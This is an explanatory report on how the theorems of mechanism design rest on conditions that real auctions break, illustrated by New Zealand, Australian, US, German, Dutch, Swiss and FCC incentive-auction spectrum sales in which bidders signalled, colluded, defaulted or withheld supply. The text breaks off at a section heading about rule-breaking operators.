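# How formal guarantees in mechanism design fail when they are implemented

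## What does a mechanism-design theorem promise, and on what conditions?

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to write rules for people who hold private information and pursue their own interests. The rules may govern an auction, an election, the funding of a bridge or the routing of messages through a computer network. In each case, a good decision depends on what the participants want, but only they know what that is, and some may gain by misstating it. Economists in the field look for rules under which participants do not gain by misstating what they want, and prove theorems about those rules.

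Leonid Hurwicz, the economist who founded mechanism design, started from the results he wanted and asked whether any institution could produce them, whereas economists usually start from an institution and work out its results (Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2018, *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*). Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, calls this an engineering perspective that is rare within economics.

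A mechanism is a set of rules that determines which actions participants may take and what outcome and payments follow. A guarantee is a theorem that participants in the model will behave in a stated way, or that they cannot do better by deviating from it. A condition is anything the proof assumes, explicitly or implicitly. The proof is about a model, but people use the implemented mechanism, where they may have actions, information and partners that the model omits. An implementation gap is a difference between the model and the implemented mechanism that makes a condition false.

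### Games, mechanisms and equilibria

In mathematics, a game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on the strategies they all choose. A mechanism replaces the payoffs with an outcome function, which assigns a physical result to every combination of strategies, such as who gets a painting and who pays how much. Hurwicz (2007) emphasized this difference in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*. A legislature can change a mechanism directly, but not what people want. In his example, the 2000 American presidential election, the outcome was George W. Bush and the payoffs were how people felt about him.

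Most of the theorems below assume private values, which means that what an outcome is worth to a participant depends only on what she knows. This assumption holds for someone buying a picture to hang at home, but not for an oil company bidding for a drilling site, because a rival's geological survey would change the company's estimate of the site's value.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only her own. John Nash introduced the idea in 1950, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) says a rigorous theory of auctions became possible that year. Earlier theory covered only zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is another's loss, whereas an auction creates value by moving an object to the buyer who can make the best use of it. William Vickrey and John Harsanyi then extended Nash's framework to bidders with private information.

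A mechanism is strategy-proof when reporting honestly is at least as good for each participant as any alternative, whatever the others do. This is a stricter requirement on the rules than Nash equilibrium, but it is much easier on participants because they don't have to predict one another's actions. A Nash guarantee is useful only if people correctly anticipate one another. Eric Maskin, who shared the 2007 prize with Hurwicz, proved a famous result with a mechanism in which every participant reports everyone's preferences, including her own, under rules that make agreement the only equilibrium. Postlewaite and Schmeidler point out that this assumes everyone already knows everyone's preferences. They add that in a model of people trading goods, the slightest deviation by one person can lead to very bad outcomes. The simplest strategy-proof mechanism is an auction.

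### Why honesty is the best bid in a second-price auction

Suppose a seller has one painting. It is worth 100 to Anna, 80 to Ben and 50 to Carla, and each knows only their own value. The seller wants Anna to have it. Nisan first tries two obvious rules. If the painting goes free to whoever claims the highest value, everybody exaggerates. If the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, Anna gains nothing by bidding 100, so she bids less. How much less depends on what she thinks Ben will bid, and if she guesses too low, Ben may win.

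In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If Anna values the item at 100, the higher of her two rivals' values is 80, and all three bid their true values, Anna wins, pays 80 and gains 20.

Anna cannot do better by changing her bid. If she bids 130 or 90, she still wins and pays 80. If she bids 70, she loses the painting to Ben, along with her gain of 20. When Ben bids his true value of 80, he loses the auction and gains nothing, and the same happens if he bids 60 or 95. If he bids 110, he wins but pays Anna's bid of 100 for a painting worth 80 to him, which leaves him 20 worse off.

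The general argument has the same shape. Let $v$ be a bidder's value, $b$ her bid and $p$ the highest bid among her rivals. Her gain is

$$u(b)=\begin{cases} v-p & \text{if } b>p\\ 0 & \text{if } b<p\end{cases}$$

Her bid doesn't affect the price $p$, only whether she buys. She wants to buy exactly when $v$ exceeds $p$, and bidding $b=v$ achieves this. A bid above $v$ changes the result only when $p$ lies between $v$ and $b$, and then she pays more than the painting is worth to her. A bid below $v$ changes the result only when $p$ lies between $b$ and $v$, and then she misses a profitable purchase. (A separate rule breaks ties, and an honest bidder who ties gains nothing whether she wins or loses.) The argument holds for every $p$, so it needs no assumption about how the rivals chose their bids.

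Honest bidding is never worse than another bid, but other patterns of bidding can also be stable. If Ben bids 150 while Anna and Carla bid zero, Ben gets the painting for nothing, and Anna could outbid him only by paying 150 for something she values at 100. Nobody gains by changing their bid alone, so this is also a Nash equilibrium, but the painting goes to the wrong person. Nisan's definition of implementation permits this because it requires only that some equilibrium produce the intended outcome, even if others do not.

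### The general payment rule

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG mechanism, extends the idea to any collective decision in which money can change hands. Each participant reports what every alternative is worth to her. The operator, which is whoever runs the mechanism, picks the alternative $a^*$ with the largest total reported value and charges participant $i$

$$p_i=\max_{a}\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(a)\;-\;\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(a^*)$$

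The first term is the most value the others could have had without $i$, and the second is the value they have with her. She pays the difference, which is the loss her presence causes them. In the painting example, the others could have had 80 without Anna and have nothing with her, so she pays 80, as in the second-price auction.

Anna does best by reporting truthfully because her own value minus her payment equals the total value to everybody, less an amount that her report cannot affect. She therefore wants the operator to maximise the total, which the operator does if she reports truthfully. A false report cannot lead to a larger total.

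The theorem guarantees that citizens have reason to report their values honestly and that the resulting decision is right, but not that their payments will cover the project's cost. Suppose a bridge costs 100 and three citizens value it at 60, 50 and 30. The total is 140, so the town should build it. Under the version of the rule that Nisan gives for public projects, a citizen pays only if the others' values add up to less than the cost, and she pays the difference. The first citizen pays 20, the second 10 and the third nothing, which leaves 70 of the cost uncovered. Nisan notes that such a shortfall is unavoidable.

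The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that without payments, when voters may rank three or more attainable alternatives in any order, the only strategy-proof voting rule is a dictatorship, which always picks the same voter's favorite. Payments make other strategy-proof rules possible, assuming that a participant's satisfaction equals the value of the outcome plus any money received or minus any money paid, unit for unit. This assumption fails for a bidder who values a painting at 100 but can raise only 60.

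### What the second-price proof used

The proof is a few lines long, but a good deal has to be true of an auction before those lines describe it.

Anna's only choice in the model is what number to submit. Suppose that for 5 she can arrange for Ben's envelope to get lost. The price then falls to Carla's 50, and Anna gains 45 instead of 20. The proof does not rule this out, because the model does not include how bids are delivered.

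Secrecy matters because the proof requires $p$ to stay fixed when Anna changes her bid $b$. If Ben sees her bid before making his own and wants her to pay a high price, he can bid just under it. Her bid then sets her price, so she has the same reason to bid low as in an auction where winners pay what they bid. Seeing Ben's bid would not help Anna, since honesty is best against every $p$.

The operator must also compute the price by the announced rule. An auctioneer who opens Anna's envelope and invents a rival bid of 99 cuts her gain from 20 to 1.

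The theorem also assumes that bidders act separately. Ben would earn nothing by bidding honestly, so a small payment could persuade him not to bid. If Anna gives him 10 to stay out, she pays 50 for the painting and ends up 40 ahead, Ben ends up 10 ahead, and the seller loses 30. Money or favours that pass between participants outside the mechanism are called side payments, and the formula for $u(b)$ leaves them out.

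The guarantee holds only if the winner has to pay. Ben avoided bidding 110 only because he might have lost 20. If a winner can see the price and walk away without penalty, a high bid no longer carries that risk and becomes a free option.

Last, the bidders have to recognize which bid is best, which the theorem does not guarantee. Someone used to ordinary sealed tenders may bid less than her true value out of habit, and if Anna lowers her bid to 70, she loses the painting.

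A proposition in Nisan's chapter shows that whether a strategy is best against anything the other players can do depends on which actions are available. It starts with an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the others' strategies, whatever private information the players hold. If every action that nobody ever takes in that equilibrium is removed, the same strategies are best against anything the others can do in the smaller game. Conversely, a strategy that is best against everything may lose that status if the players are given more actions.

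### Legal strategies and true strategies

In his Nobel lecture, Hurwicz argued that a Nash equilibrium does not enforce itself. Some economists hold that it does, because no player gains by departing from it alone and players in a non-cooperative game cannot collude. Hurwicz replied that this argument assumes players consider only the strategies the mechanism provides for, which he called legal. It also assumes a system that processes the information, moves the money and produces the specified outcome. He called everything a participant can in fact do, legal or not, the true strategy domain; this report calls it the true strategy set. A player at equilibrium cannot gain by switching alone to another legal strategy, but without enforcement may profit greatly by switching to an illegal one.

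Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, a lecture in Hurwicz's honour, illustrates the point with chess. Either player can grab the other's king at any time. Players don't because it would damage their reputation outside the game, which the rules of chess don't cover.

For Hurwicz, putting a mechanism into effect involved more than enforcement. He gave the example of Social Security, where the statute specifies who receives payments and where the funds come from, but somebody still has to check applications, set amounts and collect the money. "Genuine implementation" in his sense requires the money and information to run the institution, and legislation that authorises it. He acknowledged that others in the field define implementation more narrowly. The VCG mechanism for the bridge is implemented in the narrow sense once the theorem is proved, but not in Hurwicz's sense,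 because the town is still 70 short.

The distinction is easy to write down. Let $S_i$ be participant $i$'s legal strategies and $T_i$ her true strategy set, so that $S_i\subseteq T_i$. Write $S$ and $T$ for the sets of combinations across all participants, and let the subscript $-i$ stand for everyone except $i$. The mechanism on paper has an outcome function $g$, defined on $S$. The working mechanism has an outcome function $h$, defined on the larger set $T$. The number $u_i$ measures what an outcome is worth to $i$ once she has counted every payment, fine and bribe. If $\sigma_i$ is the honest strategy, the guarantee on paper is

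$$u_i\big(g(\sigma_i,s_{-i})\big)\;\ge\;u_i\big(g(s_i,s_{-i})\big)\quad\text{for all } s_i\in S_i,\; s_{-i}\in S_{-i}$$

It carries over to the working mechanism if two things hold. First, $h(s)=g(s)$ for every $s$ in $S$: when everybody behaves legally, the machinery delivers what the paper specifies. Second, no illegal action beats honesty:

$$u_i\big(h(\sigma_i,s_{-i})\big)\;\ge\;u_i\big(h(t_i,s_{-i})\big)\quad\text{for all } t_i\in T_i\setminus S_i,\; s_{-i}\in S_{-i}$$

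Together they make honesty the best choice as long as the others stay within the rules. Full strategy-proofness in the true game is stronger, because it requires honesty to be best against every combination in $T_{-i}$, including those in which other people cheat. A Nash guarantee requires only that nobody has a profitable deviation in $T_i$ when the others play their equilibrium strategies, which makes it the weaker condition.

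How much of this should count as successful enforcement is disputed. Hurwicz considered a strong definition, under which every illegal strategy is worse than some legal one whatever the others do. He then moved away from it, because a law-abiding person may not want to keep obeying the law when everyone around her is cheating. Myerson therefore proposed that rules are enforceable if each illegal action is worse than some legal one as long as everyone else acts legally. That is enough for the second inequality above because, under the first condition, honesty is at least as good as that legal action.

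Trockel and Haake (2017), in *Thoughts on Social Design*, object that Myerson's definition fails when players coordinate on an illegal equilibrium that suits them better. In the auction, suppose Anna and Ben must each spend 1 to attend a secret meeting, which takes place only if both come. Whoever comes alone wastes the 1, so Myerson's condition is satisfied. If both come, Anna pays Ben 10 to bid nothing and buys the painting for 50. She finishes with 39 and he with 9, compared with 20 and 0 under honest bidding. Neither would then do better by staying at home, so the true game has a corrupt equilibrium as well as an honest one, and both players prefer the corrupt one.

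Myerson accepts multiple equilibria. He argues that which institutions prevail in a society depends on custom and on what people expect of one another, and that a theory allowing only one result would leave no room for either. This seems right as an explanation of why constitutions last, but it is less useful to a seller who wants to know whether Anna and Ben will meet. For that purpose, Trockel and Haake's argument is stronger. They also observe that legality cannot always be defined separately for each person. Any one member of a committee may miss a meeting, but if more than half stay away, the committee cannot take a decision it is obliged to take. The legal combinations of actions are therefore not simply all those that can result when each member chooses from a personal list.

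Both definitions presuppose that somebody can write $T$ down. Postlewaite and Schmeidler doubt that this is possible for many of the most important institutions. An academic paper has to specify its game exactly, but the delegates who drafted the American constitution could not completely describe the actions open to the players or the results of those actions. Much of their debate was about what different rules would lead to. Postlewaite and Schmeidler allow that the design of computer protocols may avoid this difficulty. The second inequality covers every action in $T_i$. A proof can establish it for the actions on a list, but whether the list is complete is an empirical question.

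### A true theorem about a different game

Some claims about mechanisms are false because a counterexample exists within the model. Under the Lindahl solution for public goods, each person pays according to their marginal willingness to pay. Paul Samuelson pointed out in the 1950s that people would understate this willingness, and Hurwicz states formally that a person will in general gain by lying if everyone else tells the truth. The model allows understatement, so a theorem that the scheme elicits honest reports would be false.

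The second-price proof is still correct when Anna buys off Ben, but it doesn't apply to their auction because it assumes she cannot buy him off. Because the proof has no error to fix, the designer has to either make the auction fit the model, for instance by policing contact between bidders, or add that contact to the model and see what she can still prove. Honest bidding may still be best when a condition fails, but the theorem is no longer a reason to believe so, and someone has to work out the answer again for the actual game. In this case, Carla, whom nobody approached, still can't do better than bidding 50.

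More conditions can fail in other mechanisms than in a paper auction with envelopes. Many mechanisms pay according to a measured fact, such as a market price. Others run on physical devices, or as computer programs that make payments without a human operator.

| Kind of condition | What the proof takes for granted | How it fails in the formal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted moves | Participants can do only what the model lists | $T_i$ contains a profitable action outside $S_i$ |
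| Operator | Whoever runs the mechanism follows its rules | The operator substitutes another outcome function for $g$ |
| Independence of participants | Each acts alone, under one identity, without side payments | Several strategies change together, or one person controls several |
| Measured facts | The figures that fix payments reflect the world | A participant can alter an input to $h$ |
| Equipment | Devices and channels behave as modelled | Physical details that $g$ ignores affect $h$, or leak information |
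| Software execution | The program computes the specified outcome | An error, or an unforeseen order of events, makes $h$ differ from $g$ |
| Understanding | Participants recognise their best action | They choose something other than $\sigma_i$ although it is best |

"Permitted moves" includes actions that break no rule. For example, if a seller accepts any whole number as a bid, a bidder can use the last digits of hers to send a message to a rival. The rules allow the bid, but a model that treats bids only as offers of money omits the message. One episode can also belong in several rows. If an auctioneer sells Anna a look at the other envelopes, the auctioneer has broken the rules as operator and taken a side payment, and Anna has gained an action that is not in the model.

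## How did bidders get round auctions that economists had designed?

Phones, television and radio share a limited range of radio frequencies, called the spectrum, and governments license its use so that transmitters don't interfere with each other. Economists had long wanted governments to auction these licences, and Ronald Coase argued for it in 1959. Governments began doing so in 1989, often with auction theorists advising them. Most bidders were large companies, and some hired theorists too.

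### New Zealand: honest bids and tiny prices

New Zealand was the first country to auction spectrum licences, and it used sealed-bid second-price auctions (Crandall, 1998, *New Zealand Spectrum Policy*). Because the winner paid the second-highest bid, bidders had reason to bid what a licence was worth to them, and each licence should have gone to whoever valued it most.

The official list of bids in the New Zealand Gazette's *Radio Frequency Tendering* (1990) shows how thin the competition could be. The first lot in the 2.3 GHz band received sixteen bids, including bids of NZ$5, NZ$2, NZ$1 and zero. Broadcast Communications won with a bid of NZ$307,700, but under the second-price rule it owed only Telecom Corporation's bid of NZ$45,000, about 15 per cent of its own. Klemperer (2002), in *What Really Matters in Auction Design*, cites a more extreme case, in which the winner bid NZ$7 million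 and paid NZ$5,000.

All the conditions of the second-price proof may have held here. The proof shows that bidders do best by bidding honestly, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum price. If only one bidder values a licence highly, the second-highest bid is low and so is the revenue. The government did not necessarily lose the NZ$6,995,000 between the two bids, because a company that had to pay its own bid would have offered less than NZ$7 million. Klemperer thinks the sale may have been sensible economically but not politically, and he would have added a reserve price, the minimum a winner must pay.

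These cases also look worse than New Zealand's record as a whole. Crandall found that its cellular licences fetched prices very similar to American ones, once he adjusted for population. The country moved to ascending auctions in 1996, and by July 2000 it was setting reserve prices, according to *Auction 3, Management rights and spectrum licences*, the results published by Radio Spectrum Management, the government's spectrum agency. The reserve was only NZ$10,000, and Vodafone bid NZ$4 million and NZ$4.8 million for two of the rights. With a reserve that low, bidders must have offered millions because of what they expected one another to bid.

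### Australia: bids that nobody had to honour

In 1993 Australia sold satellite-television licences by sealed bid, with no deposits and no penalty for backing out. Two bidders each submitted many bids for the same licence and later defaulted on the ones they didn't want.

Suppose a company can default on a winning bid without penalty. It bids 200, 180, 160 and so on down to 100, and its best rival bids 90. The company wins at 200 and defaults, which leaves its own 180 as the highest bid. It keeps defaulting until only its bid of 100 is left above the rival's, and it buys at that price. An ordinary sealed bid forces a company to choose a figure before it knows what the others have offered, but this ladder of bids lets it choose afterwards. McAfee's *Auction Design for the Real World* reports that such withdrawals cut the price of one licence from A$212 million to A$117 million and the other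 from A$177 million to A$77 million, halving the total.

The guarantees depended on winners having to pay, and that condition failed. Klemperer observes that when defaulting costs little, bidders are buying options on the prize. Suppose a licence will turn out to be worth either 50 or 150, with equal chances. A sound company that must pay whatever happens will bid up to 100. A company that can go bankrupt will bid up to 150, because it pays only if the licence turns out to be worth 150. The auction therefore favours companies with weak finances. American spectrum auctions had this problem, with winners defaulting after long delays, and so did India's.

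Deposits and penalties solve much of the problem without changing the rest of the design. Preventing bidders from sending messages through their bids is harder, because the auctioneer wants bidders to see one another's bids.

### The United States: messages in the last three digits

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began auctioning spectrum in 1994 with a new design, the simultaneous ascending auction. In each round, bidders may raise the price of any licence, and bidding stays open on all of them until a round passes with no new bids. This lets bidders learn from each other's offers and assemble licences that work well together.

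In an ascending auction for one object, a bidder who knows her own value does best by staying in until the price reaches it. This no longer holds when she wants several objects. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) shows why with a sealed-bid example. Two bidders compete for two identical licences, and each values a second licence as much as the first. Each bidder's value for a licence is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The two highest bids win, and winners pay the third-highest bid for each licence.

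Suppose the rival bids her value for one licence and zero for the other. A bidder with value $v$ bids $v$ for her first licence and must choose a bid $x$, no higher than $v$, for her second. If the rival's value $t$ is below $x$, she wins both licences and pays $t$ for each. If $t$ is above $x$, she wins one, and the price she pays is her own second bid. Her expected gain is

$$\int_0^x \frac{2(v-t)}{100}\,dt+\Big(1-\frac{x}{100}\Big)(v-x)\;=\;v-x\Big(1-\frac{v}{100}\Big)$$

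Her expected gain falls as $x$, her bid for the second licence, rises, so she should bid zero for it. With a value of 60, she expects to gain 60 by doing so and only 36 by bidding 60 for both. If both bidders do this, each wins one licence and the seller gets nothing. The single-object proof relied on a bidder's own bid never setting the price she pays, but here her bid for the second licence can set the price of the first. Honest bidding by both is also an equilibrium, but when Cramton and Schwartz turn the example into an ascending auction, their assumptions about how bidders reason leave only the low-price outcome.

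Companies in a real sale have to work out who gets which licence, which is obvious in the example because the two licences are identical. The FCC auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997 offered 1,479 licences, three in each of 493 local markets. After every round the FCC published each bid and the bidder's name. Bids could be any whole number of dollars above the minimum, so a company bidding hundreds of thousands could use the last three digits to signal to rivals at almost no cost.

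Two telephone companies, US West and McLeod, were fighting over a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market number 378. McLeod also held the high bids on licences in two Iowa towns, Waterloo and Marshalltown, and nobody had challenged it there for more than thirty rounds. These are the bids that mattered, in dollars:

| Round | Rochester (market 378) | Waterloo | Marshalltown |
|---|---|---|---|
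| 24 | | McLeod 287,000 | McLeod 56,000 |
| 58 | McLeod 795,000 | | |
| 59 | US West 875,000 | US West 313,378 | |
| 60 | | McLeod 345,000 | |
| 62 | McLeod 963,000 | | |
| 64 | US West 1,059,000 | | US West 62,378 |
| 65 | | | McLeod 69,000 |

US West's two Iowa bids ended in 378. McLeod outbid US West in Waterloo, offering $58,000 more than it had before, and bid again for Rochester. US West then made the same kind of bid in Marshalltown, and McLeod gave up Rochester. The punishment cost US West nothing because McLeod took back both Iowa licences with higher bids.

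Cramton and Schwartz, who had first advised the Justice Department on the matter, wrote a program to search all 23,157 bids for this pattern. They checked the 559 candidates it found and kept 37 episodes. In 19 of them, the company that sent the signal placed the winning bid on the disputed licence within five rounds. The six of the 153 registered bidders that signalled regularly won about 40 per cent of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On the two blocks of frequencies open to companies of every size, they paid $2.50 per person covered, while other bidders paid $4.34.

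That gap is suggestive, but it doesn't measure the damage from signalling. Licences won after a successful signal were not appreciably cheaper than comparable ones, though Cramton and Schwartz give two reasons why this doesn't show that signalling was harmless. Bidders signal where competition is fiercest, so those prices would have been high anyway, and a bidder known to retaliate can keep rivals away from licences on which nobody signals. The six did pay less overall after adjustment for each market's characteristics, but they may have differed from other bidders in ways that the regression misses. Cramton and Schwartz also say that their evidence about intent is circumstantial.

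### Germany and Austria: agreeing without talking

In 1999 Germany sold ten blocks of spectrum in the same kind of auction. Each new bid had to beat the standing one by at least 10 per cent. The only credible bidders were Mannesmann and T-Mobil. According to Klemperer, Mannesmann opened by bidding 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10.

The odd figure makes sense once one adds the increment, since

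$$18.18\times 1.10=19.998$$

A bid of 20 million was therefore just enough to take blocks 1 to 5, and it would leave both halves of the spectrum at the same price. T-Mobil bid 20 million on those five blocks and did not bid on the others. The auction closed after two rounds, with each company winning five blocks. One of T-Mobil's managers said there had been no agreement, but the company had interpreted Mannesmann's first bid as an offer.

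Neither company had a reason to go back on the split. If T-Mobil had bid 22 million on blocks 6 to 10, Mannesmann could have replied with the same bid on blocks 1 to 5, and both would have paid 10 per cent more for the same number of blocks. The designers had intended the increment to keep the auction moving, but it also let bidders signal a price that both would recognise.

In Austria's 2000 spectrum auction, six companies competed for twelve identical blocks. Before the sale, Telekom Austria, the largest of them, publicly offered to settle for two blocks and said it would bid for a third if a rival did. Each company ended up with two blocks at slightly above the low reserve price. Klemperer (2002), in *Using and Abusing Economic Theory*, puts that price at perhaps a third of what the blocks were worth to them.

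All of these were legal strategies in Hurwicz's sense, at least under the auction rules. The models treated a bid only as an offer of money and assumed that each bidder acted alone. Klemperer doubts that law alone can prevent such bidding, because rules broad enough to outlaw it would also hamper honest bidders. He prefers to change the auction design by requiring round numbers or fixed increments, keeping bidders anonymous, and selling fewer, larger lots that are harder for bidders to divide among themselves.

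The FCC adopted some of this. It later made bidders choose from a short list of preset increments, at first nine of them, so they could no longer put a market number in the digits of a bid. But bidders could still retaliate without a code. In the 1996–97 auction, NextWave outbid NorthCoast for a licence in Canton, Ohio. NorthCoast replied by topping a bid that NextWave had held in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, for more than a hundred rounds. NextWave paid more to recover Harrisburg, and NorthCoast won Canton. Fourteen of the 37 episodes that Cramton and Schwartz counted used no code. Hiding the bidders' names does more to prevent this, because a company that can't see what its rival holds doesn't know where to retaliate. But it also means that honest bidders learn less from the bidding, and letting them learn from it was a main reason for holding an open auction.

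### The Netherlands and Switzerland: bidders who never came

Six European countries auctioned very similar licences for third-generation (3G) mobile phones in 2000. Klemperer gives the proceeds, in euros per head of population, as 650 in the United Kingdom, 615 in Germany, 240 in Italy, 170 in the Netherlands, 100 in Austria and 20 in Switzerland. Bidders' valuations fell with telecom shares during the year, but he estimates that the licences were worth between 300 and 700 euros per head in every one of these sales, so the fall explains only part of the difference in proceeds.

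Many of the other problems depended on which companies chose to bid. Suppose a licence is worth 500 to a company that already runs a network and 400 to a newcomer, and that preparing a bid costs 5. In an ascending auction, the established company can always outbid the newcomer. The newcomer expects to lose and doesn't want to waste the 5, so it doesn't enter, and the established company pays only the reserve price. If bids are sealed and the winner pays what it bid, the established company might offer only 380 in the hope of a bargain. A newcomer could then win with a bid of 390, and that chance may be enough to justify spending the 5.

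The Dutch government offered five licences in an ascending auction, with a limit of one per bidder. The country had five established operators, but one newcomer, Versatel, entered anyway. During the bidding, Telfort, one of the five, sent Versatel a letter threatening to sue for damages if it kept bidding. Telfort argued that Versatel must know it would lose and was bidding either to raise its competitors' costs or to get access to their networks. The government did not investigate. Versatel quit, and the sale raised less than 30 per cent of the official forecast.

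Nobody punished Telfort. Klemperer points out that with six bidders left for five licences, expelling one would have ended the auction immediately. A fine might have needed to be hundreds of millions of dollars, or even billions, to deter bidders. The rules against intimidation were not enforceable in Myerson's sense, because breaking them was more profitable than obeying them, even when everyone else obeyed.

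Switzerland's result was worse. Nine companies were interested in its four licences, which were again limited to one per bidder. Some weak bidders dropped out because they had little chance in an ascending auction, as consultants had told at least one of them. The government also allowed companies to form joint bids at the last minute. In the final week the number of bidders fell from nine to four, so each could get a licence at the reserve price without competing. That price was a thirtieth of what Britain and Germany had raised per head. Standard models assume a fixed number of bidders who bid separately, but the Swiss rules discouraged weak bidders from taking part and allowed the others to combine.

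A bidder can also discourage rivals from competing. Before the 1995 American sale of a mobile licence for Los Angeles, the local telephone company, Pacific Telephone, hired a prominent auction theorist to give the rest of the industry seminars on the winner's curse. When nobody is sure what a prize is worth, the winner tends to be whoever has overestimated it most, so a newcomer that outbids a well-informed local company has particular cause to worry. The theory was sound, and it helped Pacific Telephone because its competitors believed it. The Los Angeles licence sold for $26 per head, while the licence for Chicago, which the industry thought less valuable but where the main local company could not bid, sold for $31.

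In 2000, Turkey's government sold two telecom licences one after the other and set the reserve price for the second at whatever the first had fetched. One company bid far more for the first licence than it could have been worth if a rival held the second. Nobody would match that price, so the second licence went unsold and the company avoided that competitor. Bids were supposed to reflect the value of one licence, but this rule let the winning bid also determine whether the winner would face a rival.

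Denmark sold four 3G licences in late 2001, in a much weaker market and with four established operators. After seeing the Dutch auction, its designers chose sealed bids. A serious newcomer took part, and revenue per head was more than double that of Switzerland, Belgium or Greece, the other European countries to sell 3G licences from late 2000 on. This is one case, but the comparison with the Dutch auction is fair because the two countries started from similar positions.

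However, sealed bids don't guarantee that rivals will enter. Britain sold regional television franchises by sealed bid in 1991 and required a detailed programming plan for each region. In the Midlands, the existing broadcaster worked out that nobody else had prepared a plan, so it bid a twentieth of a penny per head of population and won. The franchises for several other regions sold for between £9.36 and £15.88 per head.

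### The incentive auction: withholding supply in silence

In 2016 and 2017 the FCC ran a more elaborate sale, the incentive auction, in which it bought licences back from television stations and sold the frequencies to mobile operators. In the buying half, the price offered to each station fell round by round. A station could leave in any round and go on broadcasting, but the FCC then had to find it a channel in a smaller band. When that band no longer had room to guarantee a channel for a station still in the auction, the FCC froze the station's price and bought it out at that price. Stations saw little beyond their own price, and the FCC forbade them to communicate with each other.

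Theorists had proved that an owner's best strategy was to bid honestly, staying in the auction until the price fell to the station's value as a business and then leaving. The proof assumes that every bidder is "single-minded", which here means having only one station to sell, but many owners had several. *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference this makes with an example of three stations, only one of which can stay on the air.

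Suppose one firm owns station A, worth 100, and station C, worth 300, while another owns station B, worth 500. Only one channel is available, so the FCC must buy two of the three stations. The price starts at 900 and falls. If both firms bid honestly, B's owner drops out at 500 and B keeps broadcasting. The FCC buys A and C for 500 each, and the first firm gains 400 on A and 200 on C, or 600 in all. If the first firm instead withdraws C at the start, C takes the only channel and the FCC must buy A and B for 900 each. The firm then gains 800 on A alone. The FCC pays 1,800 instead of 1,000, and B closes instead of C, although B is worth 200 more.

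Withholding a station is profitable when the gain from a higher price on the station sold exceeds the profit given up on the one withheld. In this example, the gain is 400 and the profit given up is 200. The actual auction scaled prices up for stations that reached more people or were harder to fit into the band. An owner therefore did best by selling a station with a high scale factor and withholding one with a low scale factor and a high value as a business.

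The theorem behind the auction also guarantees that no coalition of separate single-station owners can deviate in a way that makes every member strictly better off. The example is consistent with this, because if A and C had different owners, C's owner would lose 200 by leaving early and would refuse unless A's owner paid. Common ownership makes the payment unnecessary, since the same owner takes both the loss and the gain.

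Doraszelski and colleagues estimated the cost of withholding by valuing every eligible station from data on its finances and simulating the auction twice, once with honest bidding and once with owners who withheld stations when it was profitable. In the simulation, withholding raised payouts by 13.5 per cent at the amount of spectrum the FCC finally cleared, and by 42.4 per cent at the larger amount it first aimed for. If withholding also raised payouts by 13.5 per cent in the real auction, it accounted for about $1.2 billion of the $10.1 billion the FCC paid stations.

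These results come from simulations that assume all 2,194 eligible stations took part, when only 1,029 did. The model also predicts lower payouts than the FCC made. Doraszelski and colleagues attribute much of that gap to simplifications that, they argue, understate the effect of withholding. The owners' behaviour was broadly consistent with the theory. Private equity firms bought stations before the auction, sold 40 per cent of them in it, usually at a substantial profit, and sold another 54 per cent soon afterwards at a loss. A firm that had withheld stations would behave this way, but so might a firm getting rid of stations that the FCC turned out not to need.

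Bidders don't need to communicate to use this strategy, so hiding names and banning communication do not prevent it. Doraszelski and colleagues propose a different rule that would stop an owner from withdrawing only the stations that were unlikely to earn much in the auction while leaving its others in. In their simulations, this rule removes between 71 and 89 per cent of the extra cost.

### Had economists seen it coming?

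Governments still raised a lot of money. The FCC's first auction, in 1994, raised $617 million from ten licences, and regulators have held more than a hundred spectrum auctions since, according to the consultancy CEPA's *Spectrum auction note* (2023). The European and Asian 3G sales brought in over 100 billion euros. The incentive auction raised $19.6 billion from mobile operators and left more than $7 billion for the US Treasury; Doraszelski and colleagues themselves call it a triumph of market design. On the evidence so far, bidders' tricks in the cheap 3G sales moved money from taxpayers to shareholders, but Klemperer finds no clear evidence that those sales gave licences to the wrong companies.

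Large totals don't show that a design worked well, though, since Switzerland also sold all its licences. Klemperer complains that economists knew enough to avoid the failures but were focusing on other questions. Students of auctions learn the revenue equivalence theorem, which states that, with a fixed number of bidders whose private information is independent, the standard auction forms raise the same amount on average. They also learn Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber's result that an ascending auction raises more than sealed bids if the bidders' information is positively related in a suitable way. Klemperer thinks this second result swayed the Dutch planners. He reckons that it might explain a difference between 640 and 650 euros per head in 3G auction revenue, but the actual figures ranged from 20 to 650.

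Undergraduate textbooks already covered the points that mattered. Firms can sustain a cartel if they can identify a division of the market, agree on it, detect cheating, punish it and keep outsiders away. Klemperer argues that an ascending auction for several licences helps them do all five. He and others had predicted the Dutch result in the Dutch press before the sale. He did have an interest in the argument. He had invented a rival format that ends an ascending auction with a round of sealed bids, and he was the principal auction theorist advising on the British sale, which raised the most per head of the six. That sale was a plain ascending auction. It worked because there was a fifth licence that none of the four established operators could take, and thirteen companies entered.

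Economists advising the FCC had also considered the risks. *Selling Spectrum Rights* (McMillan, 1994) presents the FCC's auction as a case study in applying economic theory. Klemperer quotes McMillan, who was a consultant to the FCC, as explaining that the theorists judged other problems with the ascending design "to be outweighed by the bidders' ability to learn from other bids". CEPA names Robert Wilson among the advisers. In 1979, Wilson had published the first analysis of how bidders for several objects can hold back demand to keep prices low. The advisers had to judge whether that effect would outweigh the gain from open bidding, because they knew from the theorems the direction of each effect but not its size.

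## What if the party that runs the mechanism breaks its rules?

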